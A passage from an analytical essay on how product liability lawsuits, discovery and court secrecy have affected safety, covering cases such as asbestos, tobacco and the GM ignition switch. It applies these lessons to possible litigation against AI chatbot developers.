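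The documents came to light soon afterwards. They were the letters of Sumner Simpson, a former president of Raybestos-Manhattan, which made asbestos brake linings, and they had been kept in a box in a company vault. In 1935 Simpson wrote, "The less said about asbestos, the better off we are." Ron Motley of the law firm Ness Motley made the most of the letters. He shared them with other lawyers, the press and Congress, according to Reuters' *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019). He already had about 350 asbestos cases by November 1978, according to a news report from that month carried by Common Dreams (2024).

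*Borel* had let lawyers argue that the companies should have known. Simpson's letters let them argue that executives did know and kept quiet, and evidence of that can lead to punitive damages. By 1982 plaintiffs were using the letters to make this argument, as an opinion by Judge Ackerman records.

Schachtman Law, a blog critical of the litigation, disputes how much difference the manufacturers' silence made. It argues that insulation workers had known about asbestosis since 1930. If so, a warning would have told them little about that disease. The argument is weaker for cancer because, as the blog says, scientists, companies and regulators recognised that risk later.

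About a decade passed between Tomplait's suit and Simpson's letters, and it took longer for a few firms to dominate. Ten firms had a quarter of all asbestos claims by 1985 and three-quarters of new ones by 1996. The early lawyers mostly funded their work as they went. Building this expertise involved losing Tomplait's suit and spending years on work that might have earned nothing. Many workers went on breathing the dust while the lawyers learned.

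Asbestos mostly disappeared from the American market rather than becoming safer. Consumption peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1973, the year of the *Borel* ruling, and had fallen to roughly 15,000 by 2000. A general ban doesn't explain the fall, because a court overturned most of the government's 1989 ban two years later. The fear of lawsuits surely contributed, but so did workplace limits on dust, bad publicity and the arrival of substitutes. It is also easier for litigation to drive a product off the market than to improve it, because the manufacturer only has to conclude that the product is no longer worth selling, and nobody has to work out a better design.

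### Cars

Cars were going to stay on the market, so lawyers who sued carmakers had to show how a particular model could have been better. The Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s, had a fuel tank that could leak and catch fire in a rear-end collision. In April 1974 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked the federal regulator to order a recall, based on attorneys' reports of three deaths and four serious injuries.

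The recall came only in 1978, after a magazine exposé and after a California jury had awarded a badly burned young man $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. The center, which has an obvious interest in the story, says the regulator opened its investigation because of the petition and the publicity. Lawyers had supplied the first evidence, and a verdict later helped make the danger famous, but the magazine and the regulator were also necessary. Besides paying damages, Ford changed the design of the recalled cars by adding a plastic shield and a better filler pipe.

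Around 1980, plaintiffs' lawyers set up the Attorneys Information Exchange Group (AIEG) as a permanent way to pool what they knew about defective cars. If the court allows it, a member who obtains crash tests or an engineer's testimony in one case can put them in a shared database for members in other states to use in later cases. This saves money and makes it harder for companies to hide evidence. Suppose a carmaker tells a lawyer in Ohio that it never tested a roof in a rollover, a claim she would have little choice but to believe on her own. She may find in the database that a colleague in Georgia obtained the test results two years ago.

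The database depends on judges allowing lawyers to share documents between cases. AIEG has campaigned for decades against protective orders that prevent this, according to Public Justice, a legal group that has joined the campaign. In February 2026 a business league, the Alabama Free and Fair Enterprise Institute, objected to AIEG's database in a case against the insurer State Farm. In its *Motion to File Brief of Amicus Curiae*, the institute argues that passing documents from case to case makes confidential information nearly impossible to protect. Companies do have real trade secrets, but the institute also objects to sharing because it makes businesses easier to sue, which is why AIEG's members value it.

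Cars have become much safer since 1980, but very little of the improvement can confidently be credited to AIEG. Deaths per mile had been falling for half a century before it existed, and federal standards, seat belts and published crash ratings all contributed. Better evidence of litigation's effect comes from individual models such as the Pinto, where a recall closely followed a lawsuit over an identifiable part.

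A similar database for AI would probably go out of date faster. A carmaker may use the same fuel tank for six years, while an AI developer may replace a model within months. Tests of the old model may be weak evidence about the new one. Testimony about how a company decides whether a model is safe enough to release should stay useful for longer.

### Hamburgers

In January 1993 doctors in Seattle were treating a growing number of children infected with E. coli O157:H7, a bacterium that can destroy the kidneys. Most had eaten undercooked hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box. More than 700 people in four states fell ill and four children died. Bill Marler, a young Seattle lawyer, represented many of the victims and won $15.6 million for a girl who had spent weeks in a coma. In 1998 he and two lawyers who had defended Jack in the Box started a firm that specialises in food poisoning.

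Five years is quick, mainly because the government does much of the expensive work. Health departments interview patients and trace what they ate. If a laboratory finds the same strain in a patient and in a batch of beef, the lawyer has most of her proof of causation before spending any money on it. Asbestos lawyers had to pay for much of their own research. People suing over a chatbot have the conversation logs, but no laboratory test can link a user's delusion to the chatbot.

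Restaurants kept selling hamburgers, and the hamburgers became safer. In 1994 the Department of Agriculture made it illegal to sell ground beef containing E. coli O157:H7, and by 2011 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had reported that infections were down by almost half since 1997. The decline alone doesn't show how much lawsuits contributed.

The fullest account is in *Outbreak*, a 2019 history of American food safety by the law professor Timothy Lytton. In an earlier interview (Andrews 2015, *Lytton Interview*), Lytton called litigation one of three pillars of the system, alongside regulation and private industry standards. In the title of the book's hamburger chapter, as the University of Chicago Press lists it, he writes that news coverage and lawsuits "facilitate policy change", a weaker claim than that they cause it. The lawsuits kept the outbreak in the news and made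 it expensive, while officials wrote the new rules.

Buyers also did a lot to make food safer. Jack in the Box hired a food scientist and made its suppliers test their beef, though no court had ordered this. Food Safety News' *Lytton analyzes food safety from Mom's countertop to top B2B relationships* (2019) says that Lytton's book pays particular attention to such checks between businesses, including private audits and liability insurance. A supermarket can refuse to stock a farm's lettuce until an auditor approves the farm, and an insurer can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it. Both have a stronger motive to do so if they expect to share the cost of an outbreak, so lawyers deserve some indirect credit for the results. But audits can be worthless. In 2011 an auditor gave a Colorado melon farm 96 points out of 100, and soon afterwards its cantaloupes caused an outbreak that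 killed 33 people.

Winters (2020), in *Review of Outbreak*, notes that Lytton treats food safety as a complex adaptive system, in which each participant keeps adjusting to the others. This makes it difficult to tell how much each participant has improved food safety, and the total improvement may be small. The law professor Stephen Sugarman, in a flyer from AFDO (2020), an association of food and drug officials, says Lytton argues persuasively that "we don't have firm scientific knowledge" of how well most food safety measures have worked, if they have worked at all.

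Two comparisons suggest that litigation played a supporting part. First, some of the greatest advances came long before lawyers like Marler. barfblog's *Foodborne illness and the struggle for food safety* (2020) lists the cleanup of the milk supply, which began in the 19th century, and the fight against botulism in canned food in the 1920s. Second, E. coli infections fell by almost half, while salmonella infections did not fall at all. Victims could sue over either, but the government had banned only the E. coli from raw ground beef and still let companies sell raw chicken with salmonella on it. The two bacteria differ in other ways, so this isn't proof, but it suggests that the ban accomplished something that the threat of a lawsuit hadn't.

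The threat may also be smaller than Marler's fame implies. According to *Expert discusses the U.S. food safety system* (Marquez, 2019), contaminated food makes 48 million Americans ill every year and kills 3,000. Most of them never find out which meal was responsible. In the economic model's terms, a food company pays for only a small share of the harm it does, except when health officials trace an outbreak.

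### The suits against gun makers

These three histories are well known because the lawyers won. Firms that spent years and all their savings on a failed case usually don't get written about. Anyone who judged litigation by the asbestos, Pinto and hamburger cases would therefore expect too much of it.

The suits against gun makers had nearly everything that the successful campaigns had. From 1998 onwards, more than thirty cities and counties sued the industry, arguing that it sold guns without adequate safety features and supplied dealers who armed criminals. Some of their lawyers were newly "bankrolled with tobacco winnings," as Kritzer puts it, and they had experts, experience and government clients. By 2001 he was already citing the suits as an example of failure, adding that such firms could now afford to lose.

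The lawyers who sued gun makers lacked a legal theory that fitted the product. Asbestos injured people who used it as the manufacturer intended, and the Ford Pinto burned in an ordinary collision. But a gun that fires when someone pulls the trigger is working properly, and in most of these cases a criminal had used the gun to harm the victim. Some judges dismissed the suits for reasons like these, while others let them continue.

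The suits briefly seemed to change conduct. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson, a leading manufacturer, agreed to fit locks on its guns, develop models that only the owner could fire, and control its dealers more strictly. In return, the federal government and several cities promised to drop lawsuits against it or not to file them. Gun owners boycotted the company, no other large manufacturer made a similar agreement, and the deal soon lapsed.

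Congress ended most of the remaining suits in 2005 by passing the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocks most claims against gun manufacturers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. The act has a few exceptions. Families of victims of the Sandy Hook school shooting sued Remington over how it had advertised its rifle, and in 2022 Remington's insurers agreed to pay them $73 million. By then, more than nine years had passed since the shooting and Remington had gone bankrupt twice.

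## What discovery revealed in past cases, and what stayed secret

The Sandy Hook families held out on a settlement with Remington's insurers until the company also agreed to release thousands of pages of internal documents, including its plans for marketing the rifle, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. Few plaintiffs win such a term, and many never ask for one. People outside a lawsuit can learn of a danger from it only if the lawyers find evidence in discovery and others get to see it.

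### How a document becomes pressure

Suppose the lawyer for Ruiz, the invented chatbot user, requests every test of how the developer's models respond to deluded users. The developer objects that the request covers five years and a dozen models. Federal rules, which many states copy, entitle each side to material that is relevant and proportionate to what is at stake. The judge therefore allows tests of one model, plus eighteen months of messages among the thirty employees who prepared its release. A specialist lawyer has an advantage here because she knows from earlier cases which teams write things down.

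She finds one message among 40,000 in which a tester reports that the model endorsed delusions in three out of ten conversations and asks for a delay, which a manager refuses. Before this, Ruiz had perhaps a 30% chance of winning $1 million, so his claim was worth $300,000. The message raises his chance to 60%, and if he wins, he now has a one-in-four chance of another $4 million in punitive damages. His claim is now worth 0.6 × ($1 million + 0.25 × $4 million), or $1.2 million. If 200 plaintiffs have similar claims, the developer's expected bill rises from $60 million to $240 million.

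The developer might pay even more than that to keep the message from reporters, regulators and the next 200 plaintiffs. Law professors Elizabeth Burch and Alexandra Lahav call this extra amount a "secrecy premium" in a 2021 article that Jotwell reviews. They argue that lawsuits improve safety largely by releasing information, which helps regulators act and customers choose. But the defendant benefits from keeping that information secret, so a plaintiff can ask for more money in return for not disclosing it.

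Outsiders will see a message produced in discovery if a lawyer files it with the court and the judge leaves it open, if a jury sees it at trial, if somebody leaks it, or if a settlement requires its release. Trials are the surest way, but they are rare. In the year to September 2019, the federal courts closed 311,520 civil cases and held 2,228 trials, or 0.7%.

### Why regulators may not know already

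Although regulators can also demand documents, Wagner (2006) argues in *When All Else Fails* that lawsuits are sometimes the only way to make products safer, because manufacturers conceal the information that others need to judge the risk. Wagner (2004) explains that the law gives them reasons to do this, since it often doesn't require companies to assess the harm they might be causing and may impose more regulation on those that do. A plaintiffs' lawyer can also spend two years on one product. An agency has thousands to watch and often has to choose its investigations from consumer complaints that are full of mistakes, as a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal describes.

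Discovery produces only what a company has written down, which weakens this argument. Wagner (2024), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, points out that many companies escape or delay liability by controlling the research that plaintiffs need to prove causation. A company that studies its own harms, as Meta did with teenage users, may give plaintiffs their best evidence, so other companies may decide not to run such studies. Lawsuits could therefore expose a good deal of old research while discouraging new research, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

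### Cigarettes

Between 1954 and 1994, American smokers brought about 800 claims against cigarette companies and collected nothing. Appeal courts overturned the few verdicts they won. The companies refused to settle and outspent everyone who sued them, and jurors tended to blame the smoker. Protective orders made the imbalance worse by stopping the early plaintiffs' lawyers, many of whom worked alone, from sharing documents, so each had to build the case from scratch, according to *Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024).

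Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey woman who had smoked for about forty years, sued in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. Her lawyer, Marc Edell, obtained internal company documents and showed many at trial. In 1988 the jury awarded her husband $400,000, the first damages any jury had ordered a cigarette maker to pay, though it found her mostly responsible for her own illness. An appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that federal law blocked claims that cigarette packets should have carried stronger warnings after 1969, but it allowed claims of fraud. The family dropped the case later that year, after its lawyers spent millions of dollars on it.

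The ruling made internal documents more valuable, because a plaintiff who alleges fraud has to prove what the company knew. The most damaging set came from a leak. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, copied thousands of pages, which reached Congress and the press in 1994. In a 1963 document, the company's top lawyer wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." According to a report by the US Surgeon General, the papers showed that manufacturers had known for decades that tobacco was addictive and caused cancer, and had concealed it. Litigation contributed even to this leak, because Williams's job was to sort documents for the company's defence against lawsuits.

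Also in 1994, Mississippi and Minnesota sued the tobacco industry to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. Because the plaintiffs were states, jurors couldn't blame them for smoking. Minnesota hired Robins Kaplan, the firm that had made its name in the Copper-7 cases. The firm fought for documents for years and obtained more than 30 million pages. The state settled in May 1998, at the end of a long trial, for more than $6 billion and a promise to keep the documents open to the public.

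That November the largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the 46 states that had not yet settled. They agreed to make yearly payments that depend on how many cigarettes they sell, totalling about $206 billion over the first 25 years and continuing after that. The agreement also banned billboards, cartoon characters and branded merchandise, closed the industry's research council and lobbying institute, and required the companies to put their documents online.

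Smoking fell afterwards, and higher prices probably explain much of the early fall. The companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack, or about 21%, when they signed the settlement. Economists usually estimate that a 10% price increase cuts cigarette consumption by around 4%, so this increase should have cut it by around 8%. Consumption in the US fell by 6.5%, from about 465 billion cigarettes in 1998 to 435 billion in 1999, so the price increase can account for the whole first-year fall. The limits on advertising to children would have taken longer to show results.

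The usual estimate doesn't fit every group. Earlier research predicted that the price increase would cut smoking among pregnant women by 7% to 21%, but Levy and Meara found a much smaller drop in a 2006 study of 9.8 million births.

The settlement therefore worked much like a tax on smokers. Yandle, Rotondi and colleagues, in *Bootleggers, Baptists & Televangelists*, compare it to laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which suited both the Baptists who wanted people sober and the bootleggers who sold illegal drink. State attorneys general and private trial lawyers joined forces to regulate the tobacco industry, and the trial lawyers earned billions of dollars in fees. The big tobacco companies gained too, because the agreement gave states a reason to impose costs on small cigarette makers that hadn't signed it, which protected the big companies' market share.

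The documents had effects of their own. The federal government used them to win a racketeering case against the industry in 2006, and in 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes. But much of the decline in smoking came before any smoker had collected damages. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and only about 24% did in 1998. Health warnings, taxes and a ban on television and radio advertising also came before those damages. Cigarettes didn't become safe. Higher prices improved health because people smoked less. A more expensive chatbot would also do less harm only by losing users, but they would include people it helps.

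### The ignition switch

In 2010 Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died on a Georgia highway when her 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt lost power. Her parents sued General Motors, and their lawyer, Lance Cooper, hired Mark Hood, a Florida engineer. NSPE's *Florida PE Helps Solve GM Ignition Switch Mystery* (2014) credits Hood's forensic work with finding the cause, a faulty ignition switch. The key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags.

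Hood bought a replacement switch from a GM dealer. It had the same part number as Melton's but different parts inside, according to the Chicago Business Litigation Lawyer Blog. Slides from Hood's firm, McSwain Engineering (2014), in the record of a congressional hearing, list the torque needed to turn each switch out of the "run" position as 9.24 newton-centimetres for the old one and 17.57 for the new one. GM had fixed the switch in newer cars and left the old one in cars already on the road.

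Cooper put this to Raymond DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, who denied under oath that he had authorised a change. GM's own investigator, Anton Valukas, later found that DeGiorgio had signed off on it in 2006. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that DeGiorgio had misled his colleagues too. In 2007 an engineer helping GM's lawyers noticed that the airbag failures stopped after the 2007 models and wondered whether somebody had changed the switch. When DeGiorgio was asked in 2009, he said nobody had. The federal car safety agency, NHTSA, had considered investigating the airbags in 2007 but decided against it.

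The GM case is strong evidence for Wagner's argument. A regulator had looked at the problem and not pursued it, and GM's staff had failed to solve it for years. A family's lawyer and one engineer solved it because they had a reason to take a single switch apart.

But Cooper and GM had agreed to a protective order in December 2011, so the Meltons couldn't tell other drivers what they had learned. Engstrom and colleagues quote the judge as saying that "[t]he role of litigation is not to regulate GM." The family settled in September 2013 for a reported $5 million, according to the law firm Larry H. Parker. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that families in several other cases had taken cash and agreed to let the court seal the files.

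GM began recalling the cars in February 2014. Its emails show that it had ordered hundreds of thousands of replacement switches almost two months earlier, although the law gives a carmaker five days to report a safety defect (Insurance Journal, 2014). The recall eventually covered about 2.6 million cars, and investigators and claims administrators linked the defect to 124 deaths and 275 injuries. The Meltons then reopened their case, alleging that GM had hidden evidence from them.

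NHTSA's former chief lawyer has said that with the Melton evidence "[w]e could have acted sooner." Many of the 124 deaths happened before Hood examined the switch, so secrecy didn't cause them all. Earlier disclosure might have prevented the deaths between his discovery and the recall, but nobody has published a firm count of those.

The case also raises a problem for the theory that liability deters companies from selling unsafe products. According to Valukas's report, as summarised by Insurance Journal (2014), GM's lawyers were warned that the company could face punitive damages over the defect, but they didn't heed the warnings. Top executives knew few of the details. Expected liability can't change a product if the lawyers who know about the risk don't tell anyone who could order a recall.

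### The lawyers who kept quiet about Firestone

In June 2001 *The New York Times* reported that a group of plaintiffs' lawyers and a safety consultant had noticed in 1996 that the treads of certain Firestone tyres were peeling off, often on Ford Explorers. They didn't tell NHTSA for four years. They feared that the agency would investigate, find no defect, and give Firestone's lawyers something to show a jury.

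Their fear was reasonable from a client's point of view. Suppose a lawyer has ten tyre cases worth $1 million each, with a 50% chance of winning each one, and she thinks that chance would drop to 20% if an agency cleared the tyre. The expected value of her cases would then fall from $5 million to $2 million. An agency finding against the tyre would help her, but she may not want to take the risk when she can win without it. She doesn't represent the drivers who would benefit from a recall.

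The consultants, a firm called Strategic Safety, rejected the story's premise that unreported lawsuits had hampered Ford and the regulator, NHTSA (*Strategic Safety Clarifies the New York Times Article*, The Auto Channel, 2001). Firestone, as the defendant, did already know about the claims against it. It is also unclear whether NHTSA would have acted if it had known about the lawsuits. In 1998 an analyst at the insurer State Farm sent NHTSA a list of 21 tread failures, and the agency did nothing.

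NHTSA opened an investigation in 2000, after a Houston television station reported on the crashes, and Firestone recalled millions of tyres that August. NHTSA reports that by September 2001 it had received complaints linking tread failures in these tyres to 192 deaths and over 500 injuries. Even allowing for the consultants' objections, the lawyers chose not to pass on information that could have prompted an earlier recall.

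Congress responded with a law that requires manufacturers to tell NHTSA about claims of death and injury, so the agency no longer depends on plaintiffs' lawyers to report them. No equivalent federal rule for AI covers lawsuits in general. Lawyers suing a chatbot's developer can therefore face the same choice as the Firestone lawyers about whether to tell regulators about the claims.

### How often judges allow secrecy

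The judge in the Melton case approved a protective order that both sides wanted, as judges normally do. Engstrom and colleagues used machine learning to search the records of 2.2 million federal cases filed from 2005 to 2012. Judges are supposed to approve a protective order only for "good cause", but they granted about 96% of joint requests. One California judge admitted that she would sign an order saying "that the moon was made out of cheese" if the lawyers asked her to. Of the 727 judges who had ruled on at least 25 joint requests, 54% never refused one.

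A protective order covers documents that the parties exchange. Once a lawyer files a document with the court, the public normally has a right to see it unless a judge seals it, and the legal test for sealing is much stricter than the test for a protective order. The stricter test seems to make little difference in practice. *[Sealed Document]* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2026) estimates that federal judges grant at least 90% of requests to seal. The other side contested only about one request in fourteen.

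The researchers read more than 600 orders to check whether the approval rate was high because lawyers ask only when they have good grounds. Half of the orders cited no legal standard, and most of the rest cited the wrong one, typically the looser test for protective orders. The cases date from 2005 to 2011, so practice may have changed. However, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reports that only eleven federal districts (12%) have local rules that set out the correct test for civil cases.

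Reuters journalists reviewed 115 of the largest product liability MDLs of the previous twenty years, which together contained nearly 250,000 cases. In 55 of the 115 MDLs, judges had let the parties file evidence relevant to public health and safety under seal (Claims Journal, 2019). Levine and Girion told Congress that the judge gave no explanation in 85% of the proceedings where this happened (*Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion, Reuters News*, 2019).

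Their most serious example is OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. West Virginia sued its maker, Purdue Pharma, in 2001 for playing down the risk of addiction. Purdue handed over its marketing records under a protective order. When Purdue asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, the lawyers filed some of those records with the court. The judge sealed them, and the case then settled. More than a dozen other judges did much the same in later suits against Purdue. The West Virginia judge unsealed the evidence only in 2016, after the *Los Angeles Times* had published some of it.

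Reuters also says that hundreds of thousands of people died or suffered serious injury after judges in a handful of cases let the parties hide evidence. This figure counts people harmed after the sealing and isn't an estimate of how many of them disclosure would have saved. The total is very large because it includes opioids, and by the time of the later cases doctors and regulators had plenty of other evidence that OxyContin was addictive. The count of 55 proceedings is more reliable, although the journalists had to infer what many sealed documents contained from the parts they could read.

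Plaintiffs' lawyers are partly responsible for this secrecy. They told Levine and Girion that they are reluctant to fight confidentiality requests because doing so would prolong the case and cost their clients money. As with conduct terms, the people who would benefit most from disclosure have no say.

### The case for confidentiality

Defenders of protective orders say that secrecy gets documents to plaintiffs faster. The Federal Judicial Center's *Confidential Discovery* (2012), a guide for judges, says that such orders "grease the wheels of discovery". Ruiz's developer may hand over its 40,000 messages in a month if it knows they will stay confidential. Otherwise, its lawyers may argue over each one while Ruiz waits for money to pay his hospital bills. Some defenders add that judges who couldn't promise confidentiality would order companies to produce less.

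Engstrom and colleagues don't accept that last argument, because a harm serious enough to justify refusing discovery would also justify a protective order. Abner Mikva, a former federal judge, told the Senate that limits on secrecy might even speed cases up, because a company that feared exposure would offer a generous settlement before discovery began. That would be good for the plaintiff, but the documents would stay secret. Both sides are predicting how companies would behave, with little evidence to show which is right.

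Arthur Miller, a law professor and the best-known defender of the current rules, wrote in 1991 that there was no evidence that protective orders had created significant risks to public safety, a claim the GM case now makes hard to maintain. His concern about trade secrets is still sound, and even reformers accept it. An AI developer could lose a great deal if a competitor obtained its training methods. A detailed record of how testers got a model to give dangerous instructions could help criminals, and chat logs contain private information about users. But a table showing how often a model encouraged delusions would be of little use to a competitor, and a judge could release the table while protecting the rest.

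Another compromise is to keep documents confidential but let lawyers show them to safety agencies. NHTSA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission have asked courts to write this exception into protective orders, and NHTSA argues that the law already forbids orders that prevent such reports, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal agencies’ guidance on disclosing hazardous product information gaining ground*. The exception would have let Cooper tell NHTSA about the switch, though it wouldn't have required the Firestone lawyers to tell anyone about the tyres.

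### Sunshine laws

Some states restrict secrecy by law. Such laws are hard to pass: state legislators introduced 93 proposals between 1990 and 1994, and nearly all of them failed, as Engstrom and colleagues recount. The restrictions that five states adopted between 1989 and 1995 differ a good deal:

- **Texas** (1990) requires a judge who wants to hide documents about public health or safety to find that private interests outweigh the risk to the public, and that no milder restriction would do.
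- **Florida** (1990) forbids court orders that conceal a "public hazard" or information that would help people to protect themselves from one.
- **Virginia** (1989) lets lawyers in injury cases share documents with lawyers in similar cases, subject to some conditions.
- **Washington** (1994) makes judges weigh the danger to the public before they approve a protective order.
- **Louisiana** (1995) restricts orders that would conceal a public hazard, but has less force than its wording suggests.

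Opponents of the Texas rule warned that "legitimate businesses" would leave the state. No noticeable number have left, though that may only be because judges rarely apply the rule strictly. Florida defines a hazard as something that "has caused and is likely to cause injury", so a company could argue that the law doesn't cover a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone. That reading would exclude many of the AI risks that worry researchers most.

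Members of Congress have introduced a Sunshine in Litigation Act every few years since the late 1980s, but it has never passed. In California, where a state judge is handling the coordinated cases against OpenAI, the state Senate passed its own bill in 2022, but it died in the Assembly. The bill would have created a presumption against secrecy for information about defective products, unless a substantial need for secrecy outweighed the public interest.

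## Statistical studies of liability and safety

Nobody can observe how many people would have died from the Pinto or the GM ignition switch without litigation. Researchers come closest to an experiment when a law changes what one group must pay for accidents but leaves a similar group unaffected. Suppose a state limits damages, and injuries in its hospitals rise from 20 to 23 per 1,000 patients, while in neighbouring states whose law did not change they rise from 20 to 21. The estimated effect of the limit is the extra increase of 2 per 1,000. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it works only if injuries would have risen equally in all these states without the limit.

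Most of these studies are about doctors, because every American state has restricted injury suits in some way, and the states did so at different times.

### Patients who can't sue

Military hospitals offer the clearest comparison of care with and without liability. Federal law stops active-duty service members from suing over care that military doctors give them on base. They can sue over care at a civilian hospital, and their spouses and children can sue in either place. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared the care service members received on and off base, then subtracted the same difference for patients who could sue in either place. This removes the effect of anything that makes base hospitals cheaper for all patients. The study also tracked what happened when base hospitals closed and service members had to go elsewhere.

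NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) used records covering nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Hospital spending was about 5% lower for patients who couldn't sue, and they had 22% less diagnostic testing. These patients didn't seem to die or return to hospital more often. If that is right, about 5% of hospital spending on patients who could sue was defensive practice, which protected doctors without measurably benefiting patients.

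Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive". Military doctors are more likely than other doctors to earn a salary, so they may gain less from ordering extra tests. Service members are also healthier than most patients, and few of them die in hospital whatever the doctor does, which makes it hard to detect harm from a missed test. The study may also understate the effect of lawsuits, because doctors who treat both families and service members may not change their habits between the two.

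### Capping what patients can recover

Complete immunity is rare. Many states have instead capped non-economic damages, the money for pain and suffering. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) studied hospitals in Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005. Preventable mishaps in hospital, measured with government indicators, became more common relative to states that did not adopt caps in those years, but patients did not become more likely to die.

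This is some of the best evidence that less liability means less safety. Its main weakness is that the five states acted at nearly the same time, so other changes in those states could distort the result. The indicators also depend on what hospital staff write down. If staff are more candid when they fear lawsuits less, recorded mishaps could rise even though care is no worse.

Most other studies of doctors find no effect on safety. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 of them. Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with the threat of a lawsuit and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found a link. Results for births were less clear, as nine studies found no link and seven found limited evidence of one. The review concludes that greater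 liability, "at least in its current form", was not associated with better care.

The studies were too different to combine into one estimate, so the review mostly counts them. Counting gives a small study that could not have detected an effect as much weight as a large one that could. Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, raise a more serious problem. In 21 of the 37 studies, the measure of liability included the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance. These figures may be high because care is bad. Suppose a careless hospital attracts many lawsuits and responds by raising its care to an average standard. A researcher who compares it with an average hospital that nobody sues will find similar injury rates and conclude that lawsuits make no difference.

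Studies of caps mostly avoid this problem, but a cap may be a weak test of liability. Sharkey (2005) examined malpractice verdicts from counties in 22 states and found that caps had no statistically significant effect on total compensation. One explanation is that when the law limits payment for pain, lawyers put more effort into proving lost earnings and future medical bills. Sage and Underhill add that many doctors don't know the law in their own state, and doctors who are unaware of a cap can't respond to it.

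Caps on damages do seem to discourage some suits. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), the newest and largest review, separates studies that follow changes in the law from those that only compare states. Among the stronger studies of caps and of reform in general, ten results show lower malpractice risk for doctors, three show no effect and none shows an increase. Caps also tended to reduce the amount of treatment, with no clear harm to patients. The review received funding from the Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from caps, but it reports the contrary evidence, including Zabinski and Black's.

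It found that caps had no consistent effect on diagnostic testing, which is hard to reconcile with the military study, where immunity had its largest effect on testing. This may be because caps reduce liability less than immunity does. As with the developer's $20 million safety system, a small change in liability can have no effect even when a large one would.

Changing the legal standard of care may affect safety more than changing the damages courts can award. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) used hospital discharge records to study changes in the standard, such as some states' move from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by a national standard. Quality seemed to improve when the law began to require better care, and Courtemanche and Garuccio report that the gains came in places where care had been poor. Frakes and Jena found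 no decline in quality after caps on damages, or after changes that arguably allowed worse care. A hospital that has trained its staff to a higher standard has little reason to retrain them to a lower one, so lawsuits might have lasting effects that a study of caps would miss.

Safety also seems to depend on who pays. Under joint and several liability, a patient can collect the whole award from any one defendant, often the richest. Some states limited this rule. Courtemanche and Garuccio count six results from studies of births that show better outcomes after these limits, three that show no effect and none that shows harm. A plausible reason is that a careless doctor has more to lose if the hospital can't be made to pay her share.

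### Aircraft owners who lost the right to sue

Unlike a patient under anaesthetic, the owner of a small plane can do a lot to prevent an accident. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which protected manufacturers from product liability suits over planes that had fewer than 20 seats and were more than 18 years old. About 65% of small aircraft were already past the age limit, and others passed it as they aged. Lawsuits against a typical manufacturer fell from a peak of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001.

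In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used the age limit to study what owners did when they could no longer sue. Moral hazard means taking less care because somebody else will bear part of the cost. Suppose a crash would cost an owner $2 million and he expects to recover 30% of it from the manufacturer. An inspection that cuts the chance of a crash by one in a thousand is worth $1,400 to him, so he skips it if it costs $1,700. Once he can't sue, the inspection is worth $2,000 to him, and he may pay for it.

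In a 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, Tabarrok reports that losing the right to sue manufacturers reduced the probability of an aircraft accident by about 13.6%. He explains that the manufacturers had built the planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them, so the improvement had to come from owners and pilots.

An earlier version of the study, by Helland and Tabarrok (2008), followed 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003 and put the fall at about 11%. Planes that turned 18 after the law passed showed a similar drop. The drop disappeared when Helland and Tabarrok reran the test with a false passage date of 1987, as expected if the law had caused it. Night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds from a low level, and pilots seem to have worn seat belts and filed flight plans more often. The narrowest test, which compared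 only 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes, showed a fall of about 15%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

The chance of suing could affect even owners whose lives are at stake, because only 339 of the 1,778 accidents in 1993 killed anybody. For most owners, an accident meant repair bills and perhaps an injury.

*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) examines how liability affected safety through the supply of new planes. It deliberately holds plane design fixed, so it can't show whether liability leads manufacturers to design safer planes. Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and Nelson and Drews attribute a 90% fall in sales to this increase. Owners kept flying old planes, which raised the accident rate by an estimated 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also pushed some buyers towards homebuilt planes,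 which crash more often. The estimate depends on how much of the fall in sales was due to liability, and a recession and high interest rates also reduced sales that decade. Still, Cessna and Beech had stopped making small planes because of liability concerns and started again soon after the 1994 law.

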